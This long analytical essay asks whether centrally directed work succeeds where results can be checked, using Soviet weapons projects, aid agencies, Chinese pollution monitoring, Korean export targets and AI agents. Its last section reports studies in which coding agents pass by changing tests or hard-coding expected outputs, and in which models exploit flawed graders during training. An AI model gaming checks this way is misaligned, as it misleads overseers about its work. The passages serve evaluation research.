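In 1962 Khrushchev approved a microelectronics centre in the new town later called Zelenograd, outside Moscow. By the late 1980s the shortage of good electronics was affecting even the most favoured weapons. The designers of the Su-27 fighter built it around the largest radar they could fit, because this was the simplest way to intercept targets at long range. The night-vision system for the Mi-28 helicopter was behind schedule after about a decade of work. The minister for aircraft production admitted that the country lagged in microelectronics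 and warned that aircraft construction would eventually suffer.

Measurement doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since a factory can count its chips and test each one electrically to see whether it works. In 1988 Vitaly Shabanov, the deputy defence minister for armaments, complained that officials were "often deluded by general numerical indicators". By these indicators, the technical level of innovations was rising, but the armed forces were struggling to bring new technology into use.

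Alexander had a different explanation. He thought leaders could not create a microelectronics industry by setting up a special body, as they had for the atomic bomb and long-range missiles, because such an industry consists of many small suppliers that keep changing what they make. In the 1930s the state could build a steel industry around a few enormous plants. By the 1980s a weapons designer depended on specialists in many organisations, and neither he nor the Military-Industrial Commission could plan all their work in advance.

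He illustrates the change with three American fighters from the same company. Software made up 1 per cent of the engineering work on the F-4, which used 1960s technology, but 24 per cent on the F-15 and 40 per cent on the F-18. Computer hardware made up only 1, 2 and 3 per cent, mainly because a separate computer industry had already developed what the company needed. Soviet designers had no such industry to draw on. The American air force still went through a decade or more of high costs, delays and unreliable electronics, so this kind of work was also hard without central planning.

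Alexander was writing in 1990, during a wider economic crisis, and he relies more on the structure of the industry than on a detailed history of Soviet chip factories. But he identifies a condition that neither measurability nor priority covers. A bomb that works will go on being useful, but a microchip that passes every test can be obsolete by the time the factory makes it in quantity, and central planners cannot specify years ahead what hundreds of suppliers should be making by then.

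### Counts, tests and verdicts

These projects had different kinds of clear result. A running count, such as tons of whale product, measures the work done so far. A decisive test is a single event that shows whether something works. A verdict comes from a user who relies on the product or an enemy who tries to beat it.

| Project | Running count | Decisive test | Verdict of a user or enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
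| Whaling | Catch and tons of product | None | None that changed the plan |
| N1 | Deadlines that many knew to be unrealistic | Four launches, all failures | The Americans landed first, in July 1969 |
| Tu-144 | None that mattered much | First flight succeeded; state tests not passed before service | Seven months of passenger flights |
| Atomic bomb | Plutonium produced | Explosion in August 1949 | Never used in war, but the United States accepted that it was real |
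| Microelectronics | Chips produced | One for each chip, none for the industry | The armed forces complained of a lag |

Counts suit a planner who wants to reward thousands of people, because they come in often and are easy to add up. But the people who report them can falsify them, and the counts cover only what the planner thought to include.

A decisive test is harder to fake, and a leader needs no expertise to understand it. In February 1956 one of Korolev's missiles carried a nuclear warhead almost 1,200 kilometres and exploded it over the target area. Khrushchev and other Politburo members visited Korolev's bureau a week later. Khrushchev recalled that they walked around the rocket like peasants at a market, prodding it to see how strong it was. They couldn't assess the design, but they came to trust Korolev. Passing a decisive test made it easier for designers to avoid scrutiny of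 their later projects. Siddiqi argues that this trust later caused trouble, because famous designers could win approval for ambitious space projects that no one in the government could evaluate.

A user may notice faults that no one thought to test for, such as noise or awkward controls. But the leadership can order a user to accept a bad product, as it did with the Tu-144, whereas it can't dictate the outcome of a contest with an enemy. American spy satellites photographed the N1's wrecked launch pad within weeks, while Soviet newspaper readers learned about the rocket only in 1989. Competition with a foreign power therefore gave Soviet weapons and space projects a check that boot factories never had, though it could come far too late to help.

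### A test that cannot be argued with

A supporter might revise the claim to say that command succeeds when a project has a test whose result no one can dispute. This version fits the atomic bomb, because a detonation is such a test and the project didn't need a running count. It also fits whaling, because tons of product didn't measure whether the hunt was worthwhile. But such a test isn't enough for success, because the N1 rocket had one and failed it in four launches.

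The restated claim might still be true of what command needs, but it risks becoming true by definition. To call a project a success, we need convincing evidence that it worked, and we can usually describe that evidence afterwards as a test that nobody could argue with. Failures are just as easy to explain away. A supporter could say that the Tu-144's state tests were never the right kind because officials overruled them, and that the N1 was never really under command because Glushko refused to take orders. With enough of these adjustments, no Soviet project could count against the claim.

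To make the claim refutable, its supporters would have to name the test before the work began, say who would judge it and stick to that choice if the project failed. They would also have to define command the same way for successes and failures. A project would then count against the claim if it started without such a test, ran under orders from above and still produced something its users valued.

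Soviet ballet may be an exception. The state owned the companies, paid the dancers and controlled the repertoire, and foreign audiences admired the results, but no count or decisive test could establish that a performance was good. One could fairly object that ballet wasn't really a command project, because officials left the artistic judgement to teachers and choreographers. But Soviet physicists also had unusual freedom, so anyone who excludes ballet for this reason should be more cautious about counting the bomb as a success for command.

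The more modest claim, that checkable results help, is easier to test, and the N1 provides a little evidence for it. The rocket's generator and first stage had the same leaders and the same doubtful priority. The generator worked after engineers tested it for thousands of hours, while the first stage, which they never tested as a complete unit, failed four times. The comparison is imperfect because a generator is much simpler than a cluster of 30 engines. The evidence also supports using tests to inform engineers more than using them as targets, because the generator's makers got their results by ignoring the ministry's deadlines.

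## Tests of the pattern in China, South Korea, foreign aid and public offices

The Soviet projects with the clearest results often also had more money, better engineers or a stronger customer, so Soviet history can't isolate the effect of measurement. Evidence from other governments comes closer to doing so. Aid agencies and ministries do some work that outsiders can easily check and some that they can't, and they differ in how tightly they control their staff. In China, the central government changed how it measured pollution while the locations of the factories and rivers stayed the same.

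### Aid projects run from headquarters

An aid agency can check a road it paid for by sending someone to look at it, but it is much harder to verify that the agency has helped a ministry manage its money better. In *Navigation by Judgment*, the political scientist Dan Honig (2014) used ratings of more than 14,000 projects by nine agencies to find out when field staff need freedom to follow their own judgement. He estimated each agency's autonomy from surveys of aid experts, donors and recipient governments, and used an index of state fragility to measure how unpredictable each country was.

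Projects generally did worse in fragile states, but the drop was much larger for agencies that controlled their staff tightly. Honig compared a fairly stable country with a fairly fragile one (one standard deviation either side of the average). Project ratings on a six-point scale differed between the two by about 0.05 points for a high-autonomy agency and by more than ten times as much for a low-autonomy one. Autonomy helped mainly with work whose outputs are hard to verify, such as training officials, and not with work such as building roads. This roughly fits the measurability claim.

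Devpolicy's *A new perspective on aid delivery* (2018), a review of Honig's later book, reports something more surprising. It says that projects run from the top did worse even where performance was easier to measure. That would count against the simple claim, but Honig's statistics can't establish it. Agencies rate their own projects, and one agency's 4 may be another's 3, so he compares each agency's projects only with that agency's other projects. In simplified form, his model is:

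rating = agency's usual rating + b × fragility + c × fragility × autonomy

Suppose fragility is 0 in a stable country and 1 in a fragile one, autonomy is 0 for a tightly controlled agency and 1 for a free one, b is −0.55 and c is 0.5. The controlled agency's ratings are then 0.55 lower in the fragile country than in the stable one, and the free agency's are 0.05 lower. But if autonomy raises or lowers performance everywhere, that effect is part of the agency's usual rating and can't be separated from how generously the agency marks itself. The data can therefore show that autonomy helps more in some settings than in others, but not that it works better than control in any particular setting.

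Honig sees more merit in control than the review suggests. He wrote in 2014 that autonomy had helped in his case studies except where settings were most predictable and tasks most measurable, where its net effect might be negative. In *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2019), an article based on over 9,000 of the projects, he says that tight control is "clearly superior" in some contexts.

The case studies compare the American agency USAID with DFID, then Britain's aid ministry, in Liberia and South Africa. Both agencies wanted to strengthen South African local government. USAID began mainly with training workshops, partly because it could count workshops and attendees. DFID placed advisers in the municipalities for long periods and let them work out what was needed. According to Devpolicy, the advisers had much more effect than the workshops on how well the municipalities managed their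 budgets. In Liberia, DFID helped the health ministry set up a finance office. DFID's staff realised that the wrong people were running the office before any performance data existed, and arranged to replace them.

USAID did better than DFID at preventing mothers from passing HIV to their babies. It concentrated on delivering antiretroviral drugs and counted what it delivered, while DFID's more open-ended project failed for lack of focus. As in Sarewitz and Nelson's example of vaccination, the result depended mostly on the treatment itself, so the number of treatments delivered was a good proxy for it.

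One success is weak evidence that control works better when results are measurable, but it fits the claim better than the review's general statement does. The larger dataset is also limited, because it covers only nine agencies and they differ in much besides autonomy. USAID depended on Congress for its budget each year, while DFID had a cabinet minister and more secure funding. Honig thinks this difference explains much of the tight control. An agency that fears losing its funding needs figures to show politicians, so it manages by targets even where they do harm.

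### Finished roads and unfinished ones in Nigeria

If tight supervision works best when anyone can inspect the result, it should work well in construction. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, tested something close to this in Nigeria's civil service. They used independent engineers' assessments of how complete each of 4,700 public projects was. Most of these were construction projects, such as roads and buildings. They also surveyed the responsible organisations about how they managed their officials.

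Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. In the working-paper version of *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, which covers 63 organisations, an increase of one standard deviation in autonomy was associated with an 18 per cent higher completion rate. An increase of that size is roughly the difference between a typical organisation and one in the top sixth for autonomy.

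This finding is awkward for the measurability claim, because an engineer can easily see whether a building has a roof. It is only a correlation, though, and ministers may have imposed more monitoring on offices that were already failing. Supervisors may also have monitored the wrong things, such as attendance and paperwork instead of progress on the road. Or the work may have been too unpredictable for rigid instructions, as when a contractor disappears or the ground turns out to be soft, which would fit Honig's results in fragile states. Whichever explanation is right, people don't necessarily need closer supervision because their results are easy to check, since a minister could wait and inspect the finished road.

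### Above and below the water station

Nigerian ministries differ in ways that a survey may miss. A closer comparison is possible on a Chinese river. Suppose there are two similar paper mills, one a kilometre upstream of a government water station and the other a kilometre downstream. The station can detect waste only from the upstream mill, so an official who wants a good reading has no reason to make the downstream mill cut its waste.

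He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, compared firms on either side of 161 such stations. The government had set up the monitoring network in the 1990s, mainly for scientific purposes, and chosen the sites largely for features such as the river's depth and speed. In 2003 it began setting targets for the readings, and local officials' promotions came to depend on meeting them.

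Among firms in polluting industries, those just upstream produced at least 24 per cent less from the same labour and capital. They also discharged 52 to 57 per cent less pollution, measured by chemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen needed to break down the waste in the water. On average, upstream firms had one more wastewater treatment system and ran for about 200 fewer hours a year. Local governments charged them more in discharge fees, although they polluted less.

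The timing and location of the gap suggest that officials caused it. Productivity barely differed between 2000 and 2002, and the gap opened in 2003. It didn't appear in industries that pollute little, and it faded about five kilometres upstream, because pollution from farther away hardly affects the reading. It was small and statistically insignificant where the city's party secretary was close to or past the age at which promotion stops.

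The rivers did get cleaner in these years. Average readings improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007, and industrial emissions fell nationally. But officials achieved part of this improvement in the readings by choosing which factories to clean up, so the readings probably overstated how much cleaner the rivers were as a whole. The readings also covered only some kinds of harm. Chen, Kahn and colleagues, in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, found that the focus on chemical oxygen demand in the Yangtze gave officials little reason to reduce other, more harmful pollutants. The multitask model predicts this kind of neglect.

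He and colleagues had productivity figures for one set of firms and emissions figures for another, and could match only about a tenth of them, so they can't show directly that the firms that cut emissions were the ones that lost productivity. The firms reported their own emissions, though they had less reason to lie because the law barred officials from using the figures to punish them. The government also began publishing the readings and automating some stations around the time it set the targets.

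The stations had produced readings for years without any visible effect on the factories beside them. An effect appeared when careers came to depend on the readings, so in this case the measure changed behaviour mainly by creating an incentive rather than by providing information.

### When the air monitors became automatic

China's air monitoring changed in nearly the opposite way. Officials already had strong reasons to report clean air, and the government then made it harder for them to lie.

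Local environmental bureaus used to collect readings of PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, and pass them to the central authorities, who did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. From about 2012 the government connected the stations to a network that sent their readings to the central authorities in real time, but kept the same equipment and method for measuring PM10. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and after the switch.

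After automation, reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35 per cent of the post-automation average. Satellite measurements of the haze over the same places did not change. Pollution had stayed the same, but the central government was now getting more accurate readings.

The jump was statistically significant in 33 of the 74 cities for which Greenstone and colleagues could estimate it reliably. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to under-report more. Cities mainly falsified PM10, which determined the government's air pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time. After automation, reported nitrogen dioxide, which mattered much less to the index, rose by only 6 per cent, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. The false figures may also have misled residents, since online searches for face masks tripled after automation, though the government was also publicising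 air pollution more at the time.

Cities could automate before their deadline, so some might have picked a month with unusually clean air to hide their earlier under-reporting. But the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, among the cities that waited for the deadline. The new system also required more hours of readings for each daily average, but Greenstone and colleagues found that this didn't explain the result. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the main findings, which held up when they changed how the analysis handled the weather.

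Axbard and Deng (2020), in *Informed Enforcement*, examined whether officials behaved differently once the central government could see air-quality results. They studied 177 cities that got their first monitors in 2015. The government had assigned each city a number of monitors, typically three, based on its population and area, so the researchers could compare cities whose numbers differed because of where they fell under the rule. Each extra monitor increased action against polluting firms by about 20 per cent and reduced satellite-measured pollution across the city by about 3 per cent.

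Officials also seem to have used the readings to decide when to act. Pollution is worse in dry weather because there is less rain to wash particles out of the air. Officials took more action against firms when rainfall was low, but only in places with monitors. The monitors had an effect only where the mayor could still hope for promotion, which suggests that officials made good use of the information once they had a reason to.

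Officials put some of their effort into cleaning the air near the monitors, as they had with the water in the rivers. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, found that pollution fell by 3.2 per cent near automated monitors compared with areas farther away. But Axbard and Deng found that pollution fell across whole cities, which suggests that officials weren't merely moving it out of the monitors' range.

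These studies partly answer the objection that leaders' priorities explain everything. The leadership was equally concerned about pollution from mills upstream and downstream of a monitoring station, and its concern did not change when a city's monitoring was automated. When mainly the measurement changed, the reported figures changed immediately. Actual pollution changed less, and mostly where someone's career depended on the reading.

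### The firms that ran the monitors

Automation made readings harder to falsify after they were taken, but officials could still tamper with the instruments. Some sprayed water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, took it out when the readings looked suspiciously low and put it back when pollution rose.

In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It gave each firm cities scattered over several provinces, to make it harder for the firms to get close to local officials, and paid the operating costs. Axbard and Deng found that monitor readings tracked the satellite data more closely under the new operators, and that each extra monitor had a larger effect on enforcement and pollution. They treat this evidence as suggestive because it rests on strong assumptions.

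The cities got round the new arrangement by buying monitoring equipment and services from the firms that ran their stations. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, studied 431 contracts between local governments and the six firms. Before the reform, 12.5 per cent of the city–firm pairs in their sample signed a contract in a typical quarter. After it, a city's chance of signing with its own operator rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to its chance of signing with the other firms. The increase came from cities whose party secretary was still young enough for promotion.

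After a city signed such a contract, the pollution reported by its stations fell by between 3.3 and 5 per cent, but satellite readings showed no significant change. Local officials also punished fewer polluters within 15 kilometres of a station and more of the firms 30 to 45 kilometres away, which tended to be smaller. They were therefore punishing fewer of the factories that most affected the stations' readings, even though those readings were improving.

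Fisman and colleagues infer collusion from this pattern but have no record of a firm agreeing to falsify anything. Cities also chose when to sign, and those that hired their operators were already more polluted. But the reported figures showed no decline before the contracts, and any innocent explanation would have to account for why pollution fell in ground-level readings but not in measurements from above. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that the loss in the more polluted cities that signed such contracts was about as large as the entire benefit that Axbard and Deng attribute to the monitoring programme.

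The Soviet army had guarded against this problem by forbidding its agents to accept anything from the factories they inspected, but China's environment ministry let its monitors do other business with the officials whose air they measured. Fisman and colleagues speculate that a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding for the monitoring work.

### Export targets in South Korea

South Korea judged results against its industrial targets very differently. From the 1960s, President Park Chung Hee's government set yearly export targets for industries and large firms, and Park reviewed the results with officials and businessmen at monthly meetings. Exports grew from about 100 million dollars in 1964 to 10 billion in 1977.

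A South Korean export target was a sum of money, like a Soviet target for gross output or sales, but a factory could meet it only if foreigners chose to buy its goods. An American shop that disliked a Korean shirt could order from Taiwan or Hong Kong instead. The export figure therefore partly reflected quality and what customers wanted, without officials in Seoul having to measure either. The Soviet sales target of 1965 had the same aim, but it failed because most Soviet buyers could not risk refusing goods. Korean exporters could also get cheap loans by showing a letter of credit, a foreign bank's promise to pay for the goods, which was much harder to fake than a production report.

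Nathan Lane's *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025) is the best-known recent evidence on Korean industrial policy. Lane studied the government's drive from 1973 to 1979 to build up heavy and chemical industries, including steel, shipbuilding and electronics. He compared the favoured industries with the rest of manufacturing before, during and after the drive. The favoured industries expanded more and became more competitive in world markets, and industries that bought their products also benefited. The gains lasted after the policy ended.

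This is good evidence that the drive worked for the industries it favoured, but it doesn't show that targets were the reason. The same industries got cheap credit and tax breaks, so they had both measurable targets and priority, as Soviet rocketry did. The government may also have picked industries with better prospects, although Lane's comparison of their growth before 1973 makes this less likely. Most of the firms were also private. They had to please the government to keep their loans, but they chose their own designs and found their own customers, so this was far from a command economy.

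Foreign buyers could judge whether a product was worth its price, but their purchases didn't show whether Korea should have made it. Some Korean firms exported at a loss to meet their targets and made up the money by charging high prices in the protected home market. A radio that cost 10 dollars to make, for example, might sell abroad for 8.

The buyer had no reason to overrate the factory's radios, because he had to pay for them and then resell them. The firms running China's monitors had better instruments, but they lost nothing when a reading was too low, and a lenient reading might win them another contract. A measurable target is only as trustworthy as the people who measure it, so a government that wants accurate figures may have to assign the measuring to someone whom false figures would harm.

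## Whether AI agents also do best where work can be checked

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on their own. They don't receive bonuses for meeting a plan or lose their jobs for missing it, so we can use them to test the measurability claim away from Soviet careers and shortages. Like command projects, they have an uneven record. They are very good at mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result, and weaker at deciding which research is worth doing.

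### Training on answers that a program can check

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then improve it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a program can do the grading, this process can repeat millions of times without anybody reading the answers.

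The Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple way to train a model on work that can be checked in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It gave a model maths problems with known answers and programming problems with tests, and rewarded it mainly for getting them right. The company did not show the model worked solutions at this stage. The model's accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

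The method compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The software subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Each right attempt gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The model then becomes more likely to reason as it did in the two successful attempts. If all eight attempts fail because the problem is too hard, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, even though the answers can be checked.

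A training score gives an AI agent both an incentive and information about what to do, because it determines which behaviour becomes more common. The bootmaker in the multitask model already knew how to make good boots, but an AI agent may never learn to do good work if its training score measures only quantity.

DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as the grader at this stage because it had found that a model could learn to exploit such a grader's mistakes during long training. A program that compares two numbers is harder to exploit in this way.

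### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this into a general rule. He proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
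- Checking a solution takes only a few seconds.
- It's possible to check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- The check can rank solutions, so that a slightly better one gets a slightly better score.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can quickly check whether they fit, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate programs and keeps the ones that score well, is good at these problems. At the other extreme, a diet is quick to invent, but finding out whether it makes people healthier takes years.

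A count of boots has most of the five properties, but it doesn't follow quality closely.

Wei points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a maths problem trivial to mark, and good tests make a programming problem quick to mark. The Soviet army's agents did something similar with blueprints and test ranges. But preparation may cover only part of what matters. Wei says that any layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works. That person would notice a broken button, but probably not a security hole or code that nobody else could maintain.

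The law fits the recent history of AI well, but Wei's main evidence for it is weaker than it looks. He observes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of them are easy to verify. But he also says that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so we have few comparable records of how AI does on tasks that are hard to check.

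Programming had advantages besides being easy to check. The internet contains an enormous amount of code to learn from, and companies will pay well for an agent that can write it. Like Soviet rockets, programming was a priority as well as measurable.

Fluent writing and translation fit poorly with a strict version of the law. Language models were already good at both before developers trained them heavily on checkable answers, although no simple program can reliably check whether a translation is good. The models learned much of this by predicting the next word in their training text, and each prediction is easy to check because the text contains the correct word. A task that is hard to verify may therefore still be learnable through a related task that is easy to verify.

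### A proof, a compiler and an enzyme

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. No mathematician could read all of it, but people only had to check that the few lines stating the theorem matched the Riemann hypothesis, and could leave the rest to the computer. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent checks confirmed the proof by the next day.

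This is about as complete as checking can be, yet the problem doesn't fit Wei's list perfectly. A theorem is either proved or not, so the final check gives no credit for being close. If an AI had only attempted the whole proof repeatedly, every attempt would probably have scored zero, as in the example with eight failures. Mathematicians avoid this by dividing a proof into smaller claims called lemmas. Lean can check each lemma too, but not whether it will be useful, so a person or a model still has to choose the approach. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, though he told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

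A mathematician might also want more from a proof than correctness. A version with 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original, appeared on 25 November. Lean accepts both, but a person is much more likely to learn something from the shorter one.

Errors in less formal mathematics show why proof checkers are useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a set of mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. A proof checker is very good at catching a wrong sign, but only if someone has translated the argument into a form it can check.

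Software tests are a looser kind of check. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns human-readable code into instructions a processor can run. They produced around 100,000 lines of code over almost 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about 20,000 dollars. The compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests in most of the suites he used and could build the Linux operating system.

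The agents had no manager. Each looked for the next obvious problem, claimed it by leaving a note in a shared folder, and ran the tests to see whether its changes had made things better or worse. This worked while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. When the agents moved on to building Linux, which is one large task, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini solved this by compiling a random selection of the files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, an established compiler known to work. If the result failed, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had compiled, so different agents could work on different bugs.

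Clear tests evidently helped a great deal here, but the workers were choosing their own tasks. This supports Nelson's view that people and organisations learn quickly from sharp feedback. It gives little support to the narrower claim that command depends on such feedback more than other arrangements do.

The tests also left out a good deal. The compiled programs ran more slowly than those GCC produces with optimisation turned off. The agents' code was reasonable but well below an expert's standard, and by the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini concluded that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem.

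The enzyme search is much harder to judge. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. A computer can quickly compare stretches of DNA with known systems, so the search suited a large group of agents. But a resemblance doesn't show what an enzyme does. In October CNN reported that the new system's function was still unknown (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

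Even the credit for the result is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them. The number of agents and the hours they worked are the easiest facts to establish about the project, but they are a very poor measure of its value.

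### Code that passes and code that people accept

Programming allows a more direct comparison, because an automatic test and a human judge can both assess the same code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has made this comparison twice.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests on 38 per cent of them. People reviewed a sample of the work and found none that a project could have accepted as it stood, even where the code had passed the tests. It lacked documentation, had too few tests of its own or was poorly written. Fixing the passing code would have taken 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for a whole task. The agent had still done useful work, but the test results overstated how much.

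For its 2026 study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes written by AI. Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of those, and METR measured the models against that rate. If maintainers approved 34 per cent of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50 per cent.

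Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Some were badly written, but others broke something else or didn't properly fix the problem, so the tests had missed failures they were supposed to catch. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could have responded to the maintainer's comments. The models METR studied were from 2024 and 2025, and agents have improved a lot since.

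The gap remains, though. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, builds on a method in which leading maintainers write the criteria for acceptable code. A solution gets points for each criterion it meets, but scores zero if it fails an essential one. The best result in October 2026 was by Claude Opus 5.5, which earned 45.5 per cent of the available points. This doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 45.5 per cent of its work. Six models had scored between 47 and 55 per cent on the previous, easier version. The same six scored between 24 and 46 per cent on the new one, which requires larger changes to bigger programs and has stricter design standards.

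An agent can also fail a test because the test is faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) audited SWE-Bench Pro, a popular collection of programming tasks, and estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. People write these tests and get some of them wrong, so a benchmark score can be unreliable even though it looks as exact as a tonnage of steel.

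All of this could happen with an agent that was honestly trying to do the job, but *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured something closer to cheating. The researchers took ordinary programming tasks and altered the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent could therefore pass only by violating the instructions. On one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. Agents changed the tests, or wrote code that gave the expected answers without doing what the instructions asked.

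These were artificial tasks, and some agents may have taken the tests as a better guide to what the user wanted. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents then did worse on ordinary tasks because they had lost useful information about their mistakes. Goodhart's law therefore applies to agents as well as to factory managers, and in both cases hiding the check makes it harder to game but also harder to learn from.

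Passing an outside check doesn't necessarily show that anybody wants the product, just as meeting a sales target doesn't when customers can't refuse. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which it did with one avoidable human intervention. Publication is a clear result, since the app is either listed or not, but it doesn't show demand for the app. The researchers also warned app stores to prepare for agents submitting spam in large numbers.

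### What agents finish inside OpenAI

Benchmark tasks are designed to be scored, so it's useful to know how agents do on work that somebody needed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents, working without help, completed tasks from the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

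| Work | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | None given | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code that serves models to users | None given | 25%, August to October |

In the last two rows, the success rate for code that serves a model was less than a third of the rate for watching a training run. A simple version of the verifier's law would predict the opposite, because serving code is easier to check. It can be tested, and it has some very measurable aims, such as answering quickly and not crashing. Watching a training run seems to depend more on judgement, because someone has to decide whether an odd curve on a graph means trouble.

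Task length might explain part of this. Agents did worse on the longer tasks in both months, and checking a training run may often take less time than writing new serving code. Serving code also has to fit into a large existing system, where a change that works by itself can cause problems elsewhere.

The definition of success also matters. Suppose that 75 out of 100 training runs are healthy. An agent that reported every run as healthy would be right 75 times but miss every problem. When code crashes, by contrast, everyone can see the failure. Checkable work may have a lower recorded success rate because people notice more of its failures. Soviet army inspectors similarly found defects in shell cases that the factory's own inspectors had passed.

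The spread is therefore poor evidence for the verifier's law, but it doesn't refute it. The law is about how easy it is to train a model for a task, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much training its models had on either kind of work. The figures do show that whether work can be tested doesn't reliably predict whether today's agents will finish it.

The improvement since March is also hard to interpret, because researchers may have learned which tasks to give agents. If they gave agents more easy tasks, the success rate would rise even if the models stayed the same. Better models probably account for part of the improvement, as agents also did better on fixed tests over this period.

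The researchers' complaints fit the measurability view better than the success rates do. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and the "AI slop" they produced. The researchers discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models, and credited those ideas to people. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last.

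### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that a "growing chasm" separates AI's performance on verifiable tasks from its performance on open-ended ones. They accept that AI is improving quickly and could transform society, but argue that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use automatically scored tasks, and so miss the part of research that can't be scored this way.

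Much of the support comes from an experiment by an overlapping group. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days for each paper, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for computing power. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

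The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions similar to the authors' own, but dismissed them on evidence from small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both finished hours early and left more than half of the money for the model unspent.

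The agents failed despite getting fairly accurate feedback on their work. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to send drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to weak findings. They lacked the know-how to act on this feedback, which was also Nelson's explanation of why schools improve so slowly.

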